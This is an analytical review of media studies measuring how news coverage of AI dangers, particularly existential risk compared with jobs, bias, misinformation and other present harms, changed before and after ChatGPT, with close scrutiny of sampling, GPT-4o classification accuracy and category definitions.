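*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI news from the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with AI news from the six months after. Earlier researchers had relied heavily on the New York Times. Ryazanov and colleagues instead took a ranking of the most visited English-language news sites and removed those that required a subscription, leaving 18, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail, Forbes and the Times of India. They used Google searches to find articles that mentioned AI, and had 5,846 after removing duplicates.

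Ryazanov and colleagues write in their abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but in their counts the average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, just over sixfold. Coverage did grow about tenfold at the five Indian sites. Google may also favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the rise, though the researchers did not think the effect was large enough to matter.

#### How they measured danger

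The researchers used semantic frames. A frame is a type of situation, such as a warning or a theft, and the roles that people and things play in it. A public database called FrameNet lists the frames and the words that evoke them. One of the paper's examples is the headline-like sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, in which "artists" fills the speaker role and "against using AI-generated images" fills the topic role.

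A program applied this labelling to all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and found about 420,000 frames. The method identifies who is warning and about what, which a simple positive or negative rating would not show. The researchers then chose 19 frames connected with danger, including Warning, Risky situation, Catastrophe, Killing, Weapon and Theft.

The share of articles with at least one of these frames rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Based on the monthly averages, the number of such articles rose from roughly 50 a month to about 380. Part of the rise in share may have occurred because the average article mentioned AI more often, 8.8 times before ChatGPT and 11.8 times after, and so had more sentences in which a danger frame could appear. Danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, and this measure avoids that problem.

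The Warning frame's share of all frames tripled, and the share for Risky situation nearly doubled. Warning also covers sentences that aren't about extinction, such as the one about artists, so these increases don't by themselves show a surge in talk of extinction. Uses of the Catastrophe frame rose from 65 to 442, slightly slower growth than for frames in general, and its share stayed close to 0.1 percent.

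#### What kind of danger

Two of the researchers each read 200 danger sentences from before ChatGPT's release and 200 from after it, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither. One reader judged AI to be the source in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Sentences in which AI protected against a danger, for example by detecting fraud, became less common.

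They then sorted the sentences in which AI was the source. The table gives the number out of 200, with the first reader's count before the second's.

| Danger from AI | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, such as extinction | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Lost jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
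| All sentences with AI as the source | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

Existential risk rose from about 11 to 17 percent of the danger sentences, but it fell from a third to a quarter of those that presented AI as the source of the danger, because the other kinds grew faster. The samples are small enough that the rise from 23 existential risk sentences to 33 could be chance. The doubling of unspecified dangers is much harder to explain by chance.

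Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift to new uses of AI for fraud and abuse and to a more general worry about the technology, which was the larger change. After ChatGPT, journalists much more often wrote about the "risks" or "dangers" of AI without naming any. These sentences could refer to extinction, scams or nothing in particular, so they can't be classified as coverage of either catastrophic risk or present harms. If all of them referred to existential risk, its share of the sentences about danger after ChatGPT would be nearly half instead of about a sixth.

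These figures don't measure how coverage of bias changed. The readers had no separate category for bias or privacy, and the 19 frames probably missed many sentences on those subjects. A report that hiring software rejected more women than men describes a serious harm, but it may not contain a word such as "warn", "risk" or "kill". The danger frames have nearly the opposite weakness to Nguyen and Hekman's word list, which could find bias but not extinction. Existential risk was the most common named danger on these websites even before ChatGPT, but that may reflect the frames as much as the coverage.

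About 1.9 percent of articles mentioned AGI in each half of the year, although the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100. An article can discuss extinction without mentioning AGI, so this is only a rough measure of how much coverage catastrophic risk received.

Data collection ended on 31 May 2023, so the study covers the weeks after the open letter calling for a pause but only about a day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. It would not show any June peak in coverage of catastrophic risk.

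### Anxiety in headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied 1,682 headlines from the same twelve months. The headlines came from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The number of AI headlines rose from 273 before ChatGPT to 1,409 after.

They wanted to measure "AI anxiety", their term for the unease that comes from presenting AI as an alien force independent of people. Their index combines nine features of a headline. Some concern the role AI plays, such as whether it is the grammatical subject and whether it has a verb that normally describes human action. Others are typical of clickbait, such as questions and the use of "you". The rest include words about the future or uncertainty, a lack of named people and places, and negative topics. The researchers combined the nine features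 using principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that tend to vary together, and scaled the result from 0 to 10.

Average anxiety rose by 10.59 percent after ChatGPT. It fell by 6.82 percent in the national papers but rose by 61.41 percent in the regional papers. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that papers with little experience of covering AI were less prepared for the sudden demand. Münchner Merkur, for instance, published nearly 38 times as many AI headlines as before.

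The regional figure overstates the change at individual papers. La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten, published 79 AI headlines before ChatGPT. The study's growth rates imply that these made up about three-quarters of the regional total, and that the paper's share then fell to about a third. That drop would raise the regional average even if no paper changed its style. At four of the five regional papers, the index rose by 16 to 59 percent, less in each case than the rise for the group.

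The index also can't separate catastrophic risk from present harms. To detect negative topics, the researchers asked a language model four questions about each headline:

- Does it present AI as able to dehumanise people?
- Does it present AI as able to escape human control?
- Does it present AI as able to make people obsolete?
- Does it present AI as dangerous because someone can use it to discriminate, kill, disinform or steal?

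A "yes" to any of these questions counted as a negative topic, so a headline about machines escaping control and one about racist software affect the index equally. Eight of the nine features concern how a headline is written, so a calm headline about extinction could score lower than an excited one about a new phone.

*‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) analyses 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and places 37 percent under "impending danger", the largest of its six themes. The theme includes both a headline about robots taking jobs and one about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". The number of headlines grew fivefold between January and May, but the collection has none from before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether danger had become a more common theme.

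Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, analysed 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and found no clear sign of a moral panic. They measured how positive or negative the articles were about the chatbot but did not sort the risks by type.

### Whether coverage of present harms fell

None of these studies shows that the amount of coverage of any present harm fell after ChatGPT. On the 18 websites, the number of danger frames rose more than ninefold, from 861 to 8,146. Lost jobs and crime each made up a larger share of the danger sentences that the researchers read, so the number of sentences about each must have risen steeply. Ryazanov and colleagues say that almost every AI-related subject took up more space in the news than before.

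That very probably includes bias, although they did not count it. The number of AI articles grew more than sixfold, so the number mentioning bias could have fallen only if the share mentioning it had dropped by more than five-sixths. If a quarter of AI articles had mentioned bias before ChatGPT, as in the three dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied, that share would have had to drop below 4 percent.

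A smaller fall in share is possible. The best hint of one comes from the national newspapers in the headline study, where six of the nine features declined. Only pronouns, readability, and words about the future or uncertainty increased, so negative topics must have declined. This means a smaller proportion of these papers' headlines mentioned a danger. But the negative topics feature combines discrimination and disinformation with loss of control, and the decline could have been in either group. If both declined, catastrophic risk did not replace present harms in the headlines. The counts for 2022 to 2024 are more useful because they list existential risk separately.

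The clearest sign that a present harm was receiving less coverage comes from before ChatGPT. Lost jobs were among the three most common risks in Chuan and colleagues' sample for 2009 to 2018. Vicsek and colleagues found fear of mass job losses in only five of 208 articles from 2021–22 and were surprised by how rare it had become. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different sets of newspapers and "mass job losses" is a narrower category. Coverage of extinction is very unlikely to have displaced the subject, since the three newspapers in the later sample barely mentioned extinction.

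## News in 27 countries, 2022–2024

Allaham and colleagues collected a large sample of English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and they gave existential risk its own category alongside jobs, privacy, bias and other present harms. The period begins eleven months before ChatGPT's release and includes the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement. The counts from before ChatGPT and the months just after it either used small samples or had no separate category for extinction.

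### The archive

The articles came from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, a free archive that tracks news websites in more than 100 languages. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, counted 96.4 million GDELT articles from 63,325 websites in the first half of 2023. GDELT stores each article's web address and a description of its contents, but not the text. Researchers have to fetch the text from the publishers' sites, and this caused the largest gap in the 27-country study.

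GDELT is large but incomplete. El Ouadi and Beskow compared it with Common Crawl News, another free archive of about the same size, and found only 4,626 websites in both, or 7 percent of GDELT's total. Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, compared GDELT with a third archive, Event Registry, and also found that the sources differed widely. In their sample, the most active tenth of GDELT's sources supplied 79 percent of its articles. Among the 100 sites with the most articles, article counts were almost unrelated to web traffic. A share of GDELT articles therefore reflects what was published by the websites that publish the most, and is a poor guide to what people read. However, Kwak and An found that GDELT and Event Registry were similar in how much they covered each country, so the choice of archive may affect a count of subjects less than it affects the list of sources.

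GDELT's search tool also returns at most 250 articles per request, with the most relevant first by default (GDELT Project, *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*, 2017). Researchers who expect more have to split the search by country, keyword or hour to get the rest. The 27-country study collected nearly 1,200 addresses a day on average, so the team must have split its searches somehow. Any articles it still missed would mostly have come from days with heavy AI news, such as those after the extinction statement.

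### From 1.2 million addresses to 16,312 articles

The team searched for 40 terms. Most were obvious choices, such as "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but the list also included "driverless car", "virtual reality" and "weapons system". A review of a virtual reality headset could therefore count as an AI article, and such articles slightly lower every risk's share of the total.

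| Step | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Addresses that matched the search | 1,218,058 |
| From national news outlets | 235,636 |
| From outlets with a usable political rating | 163,314 |
| Text retrieved | 42,853 |
| Reports an effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 |
| Reports a negative effect | 16,312 |

The team first removed company and technical blogs. It then dropped outlets that Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates outlets' politics and reliability, classes as questionable, conspiratorial, satirical or "pro-science". That left 277 outlets. A program then downloaded 26 percent of the 163,314 articles, and these came from 168 outlets. Most of the other articles were behind paywalls or sign-up pages, or were no longer available.

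OpenAI's language model GPT-4o did most of the reading. It first classified each article by whether it described any effect of AI on people, organisations or society. It then wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect, actual or possible. Half of the articles that described an effect included at least one negative effect. These 16,312 articles produced 47,731 summaries, about three each.

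The instructions for this step may have reduced the count of extinction warnings because they limited the model's summaries to effects of the AI system described in the article. A story about biased hiring software describes a system and its effects, but a scientist's warning about machines not yet built may not describe any particular system, so the model could have skipped it.

### How existential risk got its own category

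The team started with a list of risks from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compiled the list from 8 government policies and 16 company policies. The company policies mostly set out what customers may not do with a product. Zeng and colleagues deliberately left out the policies in which companies say when a model's abilities would make it too risky to release. None of the list's four broadest categories was about extinction.

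Two members of the team then labelled 1,060 of the summaries by hand, adding a new category whenever a summary fitted none of the existing ones. They ended with 16 new categories, including existential and environmental risks. Their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement.

*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used software to find the categories. The program grouped descriptions of harm from 17,590 articles, published between January 2020 and the start of June 2023, into ten topics, none of which was existential risk. One likely reason is that nearly all of the articles came out before the extinction statement. The other is that a program making only ten groups tends to absorb a rare subject into a larger one, as probably happened with Nguyen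 and Hekman's 14 groups.

The existential category in the 27-country study included extinction and loss of control over AI leading to war or the use of nuclear weapons, so it is close to catastrophic risk in the broad sense. But the study put advice on building weapons under content safety, and loss of control over the financial system under economic risks.

GPT-4o assigned each remaining summary to one category. An article counted in every category its summaries fell into, so the shares overlap.

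### What the articles reported

The table shows the share of the 16,312 articles that mention each risk. The article count for each risk is calculated from its percentage, and the last column is each share divided by the share for existential risk.

| Risk | Share | Articles | Multiple of existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, all kinds | 50.6% | 8,254 | 7.0 |
| Economic | 25.3% | 4,127 | 3.5 |
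| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 3,018 | 2.6 |
| Legal and rights-related, all kinds | 32.9% | 5,367 | 4.5 |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 2,218 | 1.9 |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 2,121 | 1.8 |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | 2,316 | 2.0 |
| Content safety | 8.29% | 1,352 | 1.1 |
| Existential | 7.24% | 1,181 | 1.0 |
| Environmental | 1.86% | 303 | 0.3 |

Economic and deception risks are both part of the societal category, and privacy and discrimination are both part of the legal one.

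Articles mentioned economic harm three and a half times as often as existential risk. The economic category includes unstable financial markets and forecasts of future unemployment as well as present job losses. Deception, which covers fraud and fake political material, came up more than twice as often as existential risk. Privacy, discrimination and cognitive risks, such as damage to mental health, overreliance on AI and the loss of human creativity, each came up nearly twice as often.

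Content safety, which includes sexual images, hate speech, violent material and weapons advice, had only 171 more articles than existential risk. A different rule for classifying weapons articles could reverse the order, since moving 86 of them to existential risk would make the two about level. In the hand-labelled sample, 12 of the 37 content safety summaries belonged to the subcategory that covers weapons, extremism and the use of AI in war. Moving the same proportion of all content safety articles to existential risk would bring the existential risk share to about 10 percent. This is a rough upper limit for the effect of the rule, because the subcategory includes articles that are not about catastrophe, such as one about a chatbot that encouraged one man to attack the Queen.

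Environmental damage appeared in only a quarter as many articles as existential risk. Concentration of power in a few companies or governments also got less attention than existential risk, with 466 summaries against 1,647. GPT-4o found only 27 percent of the test examples about concentration of power, so the team left the subject out of the article shares. However, the people who labelled the sample also found fewer summaries on power (22) than on existential risk (38). Critics say that talk of extinction obscures both harms, among others. They are right that extinction got more coverage than these two subjects, but that doesn't show that it took coverage from them.

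### Existential risk as a share of all AI articles

The 7.24 percent is a share of only the articles that report harm. The 1,181 articles make up 2.8 percent of all 42,853 AI articles, or about one in 36.

This calculation assumes that no discarded article mentioned the risk, which is probably not exactly true. GPT-4o misclassified some articles when identifying those that described an effect of AI, and it could have missed a passing reference to extinction in a long article about something else. If one in 100 of the 26,541 discarded articles mentioned existential risk, the share would be 3.4 percent.

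Using all AI articles as the denominator lowers every share by the same proportion, so existential risk keeps the same rank. Economic harm falls to 9.6 percent, discrimination to 4.9 percent and environmental harm to 0.7 percent.

About 62 percent of all the AI articles reported no harm, which fits the older finding that most coverage was promotional or about business. An editor who wanted more space for stories about bias in these years could have cut from far more AI stories that reported no harm than stories about extinction.

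Neither percentage takes account of prominence, since a single sentence about a risk was enough for an article to count.

### How accurately the model sorted the summaries

The team compared GPT-4o's labels with the hand labels on the 1,060 summaries and found an average F1 score of 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (the proportion of summaries the model placed in a category that belong there) and recall (the proportion of summaries belonging in a category that the model placed there).

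A score of 0.60 is low, but it includes categories that the team then dropped. They kept the six broad categories with recall of at least 0.7, which had an average F1 score of 0.77. Existential risk scored higher than most of them.

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hand-labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18 |
| Existential | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 38 |
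| Societal | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 299 |
| Legal and rights-related | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 170 |
| Cognitive | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 57 |
| Content safety | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 37 |

The model found 36 of the 38 existential summaries and wrongly labeled 12 others as existential, for a total of 48. If it made errors at the same rates throughout the collection, the true number of existential articles would be about 930, or 5.7 percent of articles that report harm and 2.2 percent of all AI articles.

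That correction may be too large. It relies on 38 examples and applies the results of a test on single summaries to whole articles. The people who labelled the sample put 3.6 percent of it under existential risk, and GPT-4o put 3.5 percent of the full collection there. If the model had overcounted by a quarter throughout, its figure should have been noticeably higher than the labellers' figure, unless existential risk was more common in the sample than in the full collection. The published 7.24 percent is therefore about right or somewhat too high.

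Choosing categories by recall does not prevent overcounting, because recall only measures what the model missed. A model that labelled every summary "existential" would have perfect recall for that category. In five of the six categories, precision was lower than recall, so the model counted too many summaries, by 15 to 27 percent in the test. Many of the extra ones probably described no harm. The two researchers found 97 such summaries, but GPT-4o recognised only about 5 and put the rest in risk categories. Since the five categories were inflated by similar amounts, the ratios between them change little.

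The evidence that discrimination got nearly twice the coverage of existential risk is weaker than the evidence about economic harm. The team tested only the broad categories, so there is no separate score for discrimination, privacy or economic harm. In the hand-labelled sample, 140 summaries were about economic harm, 38 about existential risk and 37 about discrimination. GPT-4o seems to have found discrimination more often than people did. It counted 2,121 articles with at least one summary about discrimination, so it must have found discrimination in at least 4.4 percent of all summaries, compared with 3.5 percent in the sample. Chance could explain a difference of this size.

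The team's published instructions for GPT-4o also give the label for existential threats, apparently by mistake, the definition of a different category, about unequal access to AI and fairness. The error may be only in the appendix, not in the instructions the model received. If the model did receive the wrong definition, it seems to have relied mostly on the label, since it could hardly have found 36 of 38 extinction summaries otherwise. The mismatch might have caused a few of the 12 wrong additions.

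Publishing the scores does not correct the errors, as TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. Of the 48 studies they reviewed that used software to classify text, 85 percent reported scores such as precision or recall, but only one reported a statistical correction. In their own example, a program that detects toxic comments was right 92 percent of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed someone's race or ethnicity, so it could mislead researchers studying such disclosures. A similar problem would arise here if GPT-4o made more mistakes with some countries, outlets or months than with others. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend using hand-labelled examples to adjust the results, and the 1,060 summaries could be used to begin this.

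### The missing three-quarters

The team couldn't retrieve 120,461 of the 163,314 articles. This is a more serious problem than the model's errors, because paywalled outlets may cover AI differently from free ones.

It is hard to guess whether the missing articles mentioned existential risk more or less often than the others. Business newspapers write a lot about companies and stock prices, which would make mentions less frequent, but Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" appeared in the Financial Times, which charges for most of its articles. If the missing articles mentioned existential risk twice as often as the others, its share of all 163,314 articles would be about 4.8 percent, and if half as often, 1.7 percent. Either way, existential risk would be a small part of AI news, and the missing articles would have to be very different from the rest to change that.

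Missing articles also give more weight to outlets that are free to read. For example, The Guardian supplied 38 percent of the British articles in the second study. For that study, Allaham and colleagues sorted news from the same archive using a different list of risks.

### Countries and politics

Although the collection covers 27 countries, about two-thirds of the articles came from three of them. The United States supplied 43 percent, and India and Britain together supplied another 23 percent. Italy had 26 articles and Iceland six. Because the team collected only English-language news, the articles from Germany and France came from outlets that publish in English and are weak evidence of what most people in those countries read.

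Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in all six world regions. No other category, including existential risk, exceeded 20 percent in any region.

Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent) but environmental harm less often (0.7 percent compared with 2.4 percent). Right-wing outlets therefore mentioned existential risk about 13 times as often as environmental harm, and left-wing outlets just under three times as often. Outlets that Media Bias Fact Check considers least biased reported less on nearly every risk.

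### Why one average can't test crowding out

These data support the claim that existential risk was marginal in AI news. About one in 14 articles on AI harms mentioned it, and its share of all AI articles stays below 5 percent even with generous assumptions about the missing articles. The claim is weaker when existential risk is compared with some other harms, since it was nearly as common as content safety and far more common than environmental harm.

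The result also counts against the idea that catastrophe filled AI news between 2022 and 2024, an idea the crowding-out claim depends on. Catastrophe could still have filled the news for a few weeks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the extinction statement of May 2023 as apparently the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to existential risk. If a third of the 1,181 articles had appeared in June 2023 and 900 articles had reported some harm that month (both figures are invented), existential risk would have been in 44 percent of June's harm articles and 5 percent of those in the other 33 months, and the average would still be 7.24 percent.

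The average also combines the months before and after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how coverage changed. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, shows that their number rose sharply from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks, including extinction, increased more modestly. Coverage of present harms in Sweden therefore grew alongside coverage of catastrophe, although it might have grown even faster without the catastrophe coverage.

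The low average limits how many articles about present harms existential risk coverage could have replaced one for one. If each of the 1,181 articles mentioning existential risk took the place of one about a present harm, and mentioned no present harm itself, there would otherwise have been about 8 percent more articles on all the other harms together. If all the replaced articles were about discrimination, that subject would otherwise have had 3,302 articles instead of 2,121, so it would have lost more than a third of its coverage. The published shares don't show which of these is closer to the truth, or whether any replacement happened.

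The real loss was probably smaller, because many articles about extinction also discuss jobs or misinformation. The team reports each category separately, but not how often two appear together.

Researchers could use monthly article counts from before ChatGPT to forecast how many articles on bias to expect in June 2023. Every article in the same archive has a date, and according to the GDELT Project's *DOC 2.0 Updates* (2018), searches can go back to January 2017, which would give almost six years of counts.

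## The same archive sorted by a different list of risks

In October 2025 Allaham and colleagues published a second study of the same archive and months, limited to outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They again used GPT-4o to identify harms, finding 36,793 in 12,385 of the articles, but then had it sort them by the MIT AI Risk Repository's list instead of their own. In the United States, 20.0 percent of these articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", the category that includes loss of control over AI. That is nearly three times the 7.24 percent for existential risk in the 27-country study, but it does not mean that the newspapers wrote three times as much about catastrophe.

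### The seven domains

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published frameworks and groups them by kind of harm. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Its seven domains each have two to six subdomains.

GPT-4o assigned each harm to one domain, and an article counted toward every domain its harms fell into. The table gives the results for the United States.

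| Domain | What it includes | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, races between developers, weak regulation, energy use | 2,982 | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation campaigns, surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks, weapons | 2,484 | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, hate speech, sexual or violent material | 1,616 | 20.2% |
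| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable or opaque systems, dangerous capabilities, AI that pursues its own goals | 1,604 | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | False statements that AI produces inadvertently | 1,560 | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems | 1,151 | 14.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on AI, loss of autonomy | 731 | 9.2% |

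The shares are percentages of the 7,983 American articles with at least one harm, not of all American articles about AI. They add up to 152 percent because many articles count in more than one domain. In an appendix, Allaham and colleagues round two of the shares up, to 37.4 and 20.1 percent.

The safety domain ranked fourth or lower among the seven domains in all six countries. Its share ranged from 14.4 percent in Australia to 21.4 percent in Israel, though the Israeli figure comes from only 266 articles, 71 percent of them from the Jerusalem Post.

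### Two studies of the same articles

The articles in the six-country study are almost certainly a subset of those in the 27-country study, making up 73 percent of them. For the six-country study, the team retrieved the text of 31,252 articles. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues list the number of articles from each country, and the numbers for the same six countries add up to exactly 31,252. The search terms and the printed instructions for finding and summarising harms are also the same in both studies.

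So one study can't independently confirm the other. If paywalled newspapers wrote more about extinction than free ones did, both studies missed it. If GPT-4o skipped warnings about future machines because its instructions limited it to the AI system described in the article, it probably skipped them both times.

The team tested the summaries for the six-country study by comparing 50 articles with GPT-4o's lists of harms, and found the lists satisfactory for 48. This is reassuring about the summaries in general, but the sample is too small to show whether the model tends to miss existential risk. If about 7 percent of such articles mention that subject, a sample of 50 would contain only three or four of them.

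Two counts don't fit the overlap between the sets of articles. GPT-4o found a good or bad effect of AI in 32,439 of the 42,853 articles from 27 countries and in 20,935 of the 31,252 from six. If both counts were right, 99 percent of the articles from the other 21 countries would describe an effect, compared with 67 percent from these six. The team may have run this step twice and got different answers, or one count may be wrong. No share given here uses either count as its denominator.

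The paper is inconsistent about which labels GPT-4o used to sort the harms. According to the text, the model received the MIT subdomains, but the instructions printed in the appendix contain the 32 labels from the 27-country study, including the mistaken definition of existential threats. The team most likely printed the wrong instructions. If not, the model used the old labels and someone later converted them into the seven domains, which would mean the two studies have even more in common.

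Still, the overlap is useful. With nearly everything else held constant, a large difference between the results is probably due to the categories.

### What the 20 percent contains

The version of the list that the team used has five subdomains under safety:

- AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals or values
- AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons development
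- AI that is not capable or reliable enough for its task
- AI whose decisions people can't understand or explain
- the welfare and rights of AI systems that might be sentient

Only the top two have much to do with catastrophe. In this domain, an article about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice because it wasn't built for the job can count the same as a warning that machines will escape human control.

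In the 27-country study, unreliable software had its own category, "system and operational risks". GPT-4o put 6,766 harms (14.2 percent of the total) in that category and 1,647 (3.5 percent) under existential risk. The team did not report what share of articles mentioned technical failures, because the model had found 49 percent of the test examples in that category.

| Category | Definition | Denominator | Share |
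|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, 27 countries | Extinction or the collapse of civilisation | 16,312 articles that report a harm | 7.24% |
| Existential risk, North America | The same | Articles from the United States and Canada that report a harm | 6.7% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations, United States | The five subdomains listed above | 7,983 articles that report a harm | 20.0% |

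About nine in ten of the North American articles on AI came from the United States, so the North American figure can be used to estimate roughly how much of the safety domain was about catastrophe. If the same 6.7 percent of the 7,983 American articles mentioned existential risk, about 535 did. Even if all of those were in the safety domain, they would make up only a third of it, and the other 1,069 articles would be there for another reason. The share for catastrophic risk in the broad sense could be somewhat higher, because the subdomain on dangerous capabilities also covers AI that could help people build weapons.

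The proportion can be very different in other material. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same list to reports of incidents, and 22 percent of them fall in the safety domain, much the same share as in American news. But according to the repository, the overwhelming majority of those incidents involve systems that lacked capability or robustness. The safety domain can therefore make up about a fifth of the total even when hardly any of it concerns catastrophe. Catastrophe makes up much more of the domain in experts' lists. Of all the risks that Slattery and colleagues collected, 26 percent belong to the safety domain, and the two subdomains closest to catastrophe account for 12 of those 26 points, or nearly half.

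The size of the safety domain also depends on the method. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* maps topics in the Wall Street Journal onto the same seven domains and finds no news category for safety.

Allaham and colleagues may already have the exact split for their articles, since they say GPT-4o worked with the subdomains. They published only the totals for each domain, explaining that subdomains keep changing as people find new ways to use and misuse AI.

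The broad categories also help explain why GPT-4o seemed much more accurate this time. On 300 harms that the researchers had labelled by hand, its average F1 score was 0.90, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study, and its score for the safety domain was 1.00. Choosing among seven domains is easier than choosing among 32 labels. A model that confused an unreliable chatbot with a rogue one would still be marked correct, because both belong to the same domain.

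### Catastrophe in the other domains

Some coverage of catastrophe falls outside the safety domain. Slattery and colleagues note that a risk can span several domains, but GPT-4o had to choose one for each harm. A chatbot's advice on making a biological weapon could be classified under malicious use, safety, or even discrimination and toxicity, which includes harmful advice.

The socioeconomic domain has a similar problem. One of its subdomains covers companies or countries that race to develop AI and release unsafe systems as a result, and another covers regulation that fails to keep up. People who fear extinction often give these as reasons. An article about laboratories cutting safety tests short to beat a rival could therefore count toward the socioeconomic total, even if the reporter's concern was loss of control.

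Catastrophic risk seems very likely to make up less than 20.0 percent of American articles about harm, because much of this domain is not about existential risk. The figure is not a strict upper limit, though. The share would be higher if catastrophe stories in other domains outnumbered the stories about unreliable or opaque software in this one.

### The shares for present harms

The headings for present harms are just as broad. The 37.3 percent figure can't be used to measure how often American outlets covered lost jobs, because the same domain includes environmental damage, concentrated power and weak regulation. In the 27-country study, economic risks appeared in 25.3 percent of articles that reported a harm, and environmental risks in 1.86 percent. AI's use of energy and water was one of the smallest stories in these years, though readers could easily think it was a leading one because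 the largest domain has "environmental" in its heading.

No more than three reported incidents a year fall in the socioeconomic domain, although it is the largest domain in American news. A lost job is rarely a single event with a date and an identifiable faulty system, and many articles about jobs are forecasts. Counts of news stories and incidents can therefore rank present harms in nearly opposite order even if both are accurate.

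False information is one of the three harms that critics most often say were pushed aside, but the published figures give only a very wide range for how many articles were about it. Misinformation accounts for 19.5 percent of the articles, and malicious use, which includes deliberate disinformation, accounts for 31.1 percent. These percentages can't be added, because some articles are in both domains and malicious use also includes fraud and cyberattacks. The number of articles about false information of some kind is therefore between 1,560 and 4,044 of the 7,983, or between 20 and 51 percent.

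Discrimination is the clearest example of how the choice of categories can change a comparison. The MIT list groups discrimination with toxic content, and its safety domain combines existential risk with unreliable software. The two domains received similar shares of American newspaper coverage (20.2 and 20.0 percent) because each includes these other topics. The 27-country study separates discrimination (13.0 percent) from unsafe content such as hate speech and pornography (8.29 percent). Together, these come to 21.3 percent, close to the American figure for the combined domain. On the narrower definitions, discrimination received nearly twice as much coverage as existential risk.

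### What left- and right-leaning outlets meant by "bias"

The team also compared American outlets by political leaning, again using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones.

Allaham and colleagues' examples point to a different explanation. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a woman, eight months pregnant, whom facial recognition software had matched to a carjacking suspect. They also objected to far-right websites in the data used to train chatbots. Right-leaning outlets often used "bias" to mean bias against conservatives or the majority. They complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, that ChatGPT had learned from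 Wikipedia to favour the left, and that moderation software flagged insults to women as hateful more readily than the same insults to men.

Malicious use followed the same pattern. It was the top category for right-leaning outlets, at 43.1 percent, and some of those articles accused the government of trying to "make AI woke" or remove conservative opinion from the internet. The figure for left-leaning outlets was 36.2 percent, and their articles blamed people who used AI to spread extremist content or baseless claims of voter fraud. Very few of the left-leaning articles were about terrorists getting advice on biological weapons, the kind of misuse closest to catastrophe.

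Both groups also covered the safety domain, but with different stories. Left-leaning outlets wrote about products that didn't work well enough, such as ChatGPT with its crude, easily broken guardrails. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation. This fits the 27-country result, where right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones. Two outlets could therefore have the same share of safety coverage even if only one had written about extinction.

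These are selected examples, and the team did not count the articles of each kind. The right-leaning group is also small and unusual, since about 430 of its roughly 460 articles came from five websites: Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post. NewsBusters, which supplied a quarter of the group's articles, monitors the press for liberal bias, so its writers could be expected to look for the same bias in chatbots. Fox News is not among the five, but Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found a related pattern in its coverage, which mainly presented AI risk as a threat from China, as overreach by the left and as a matter of individual responsibility.

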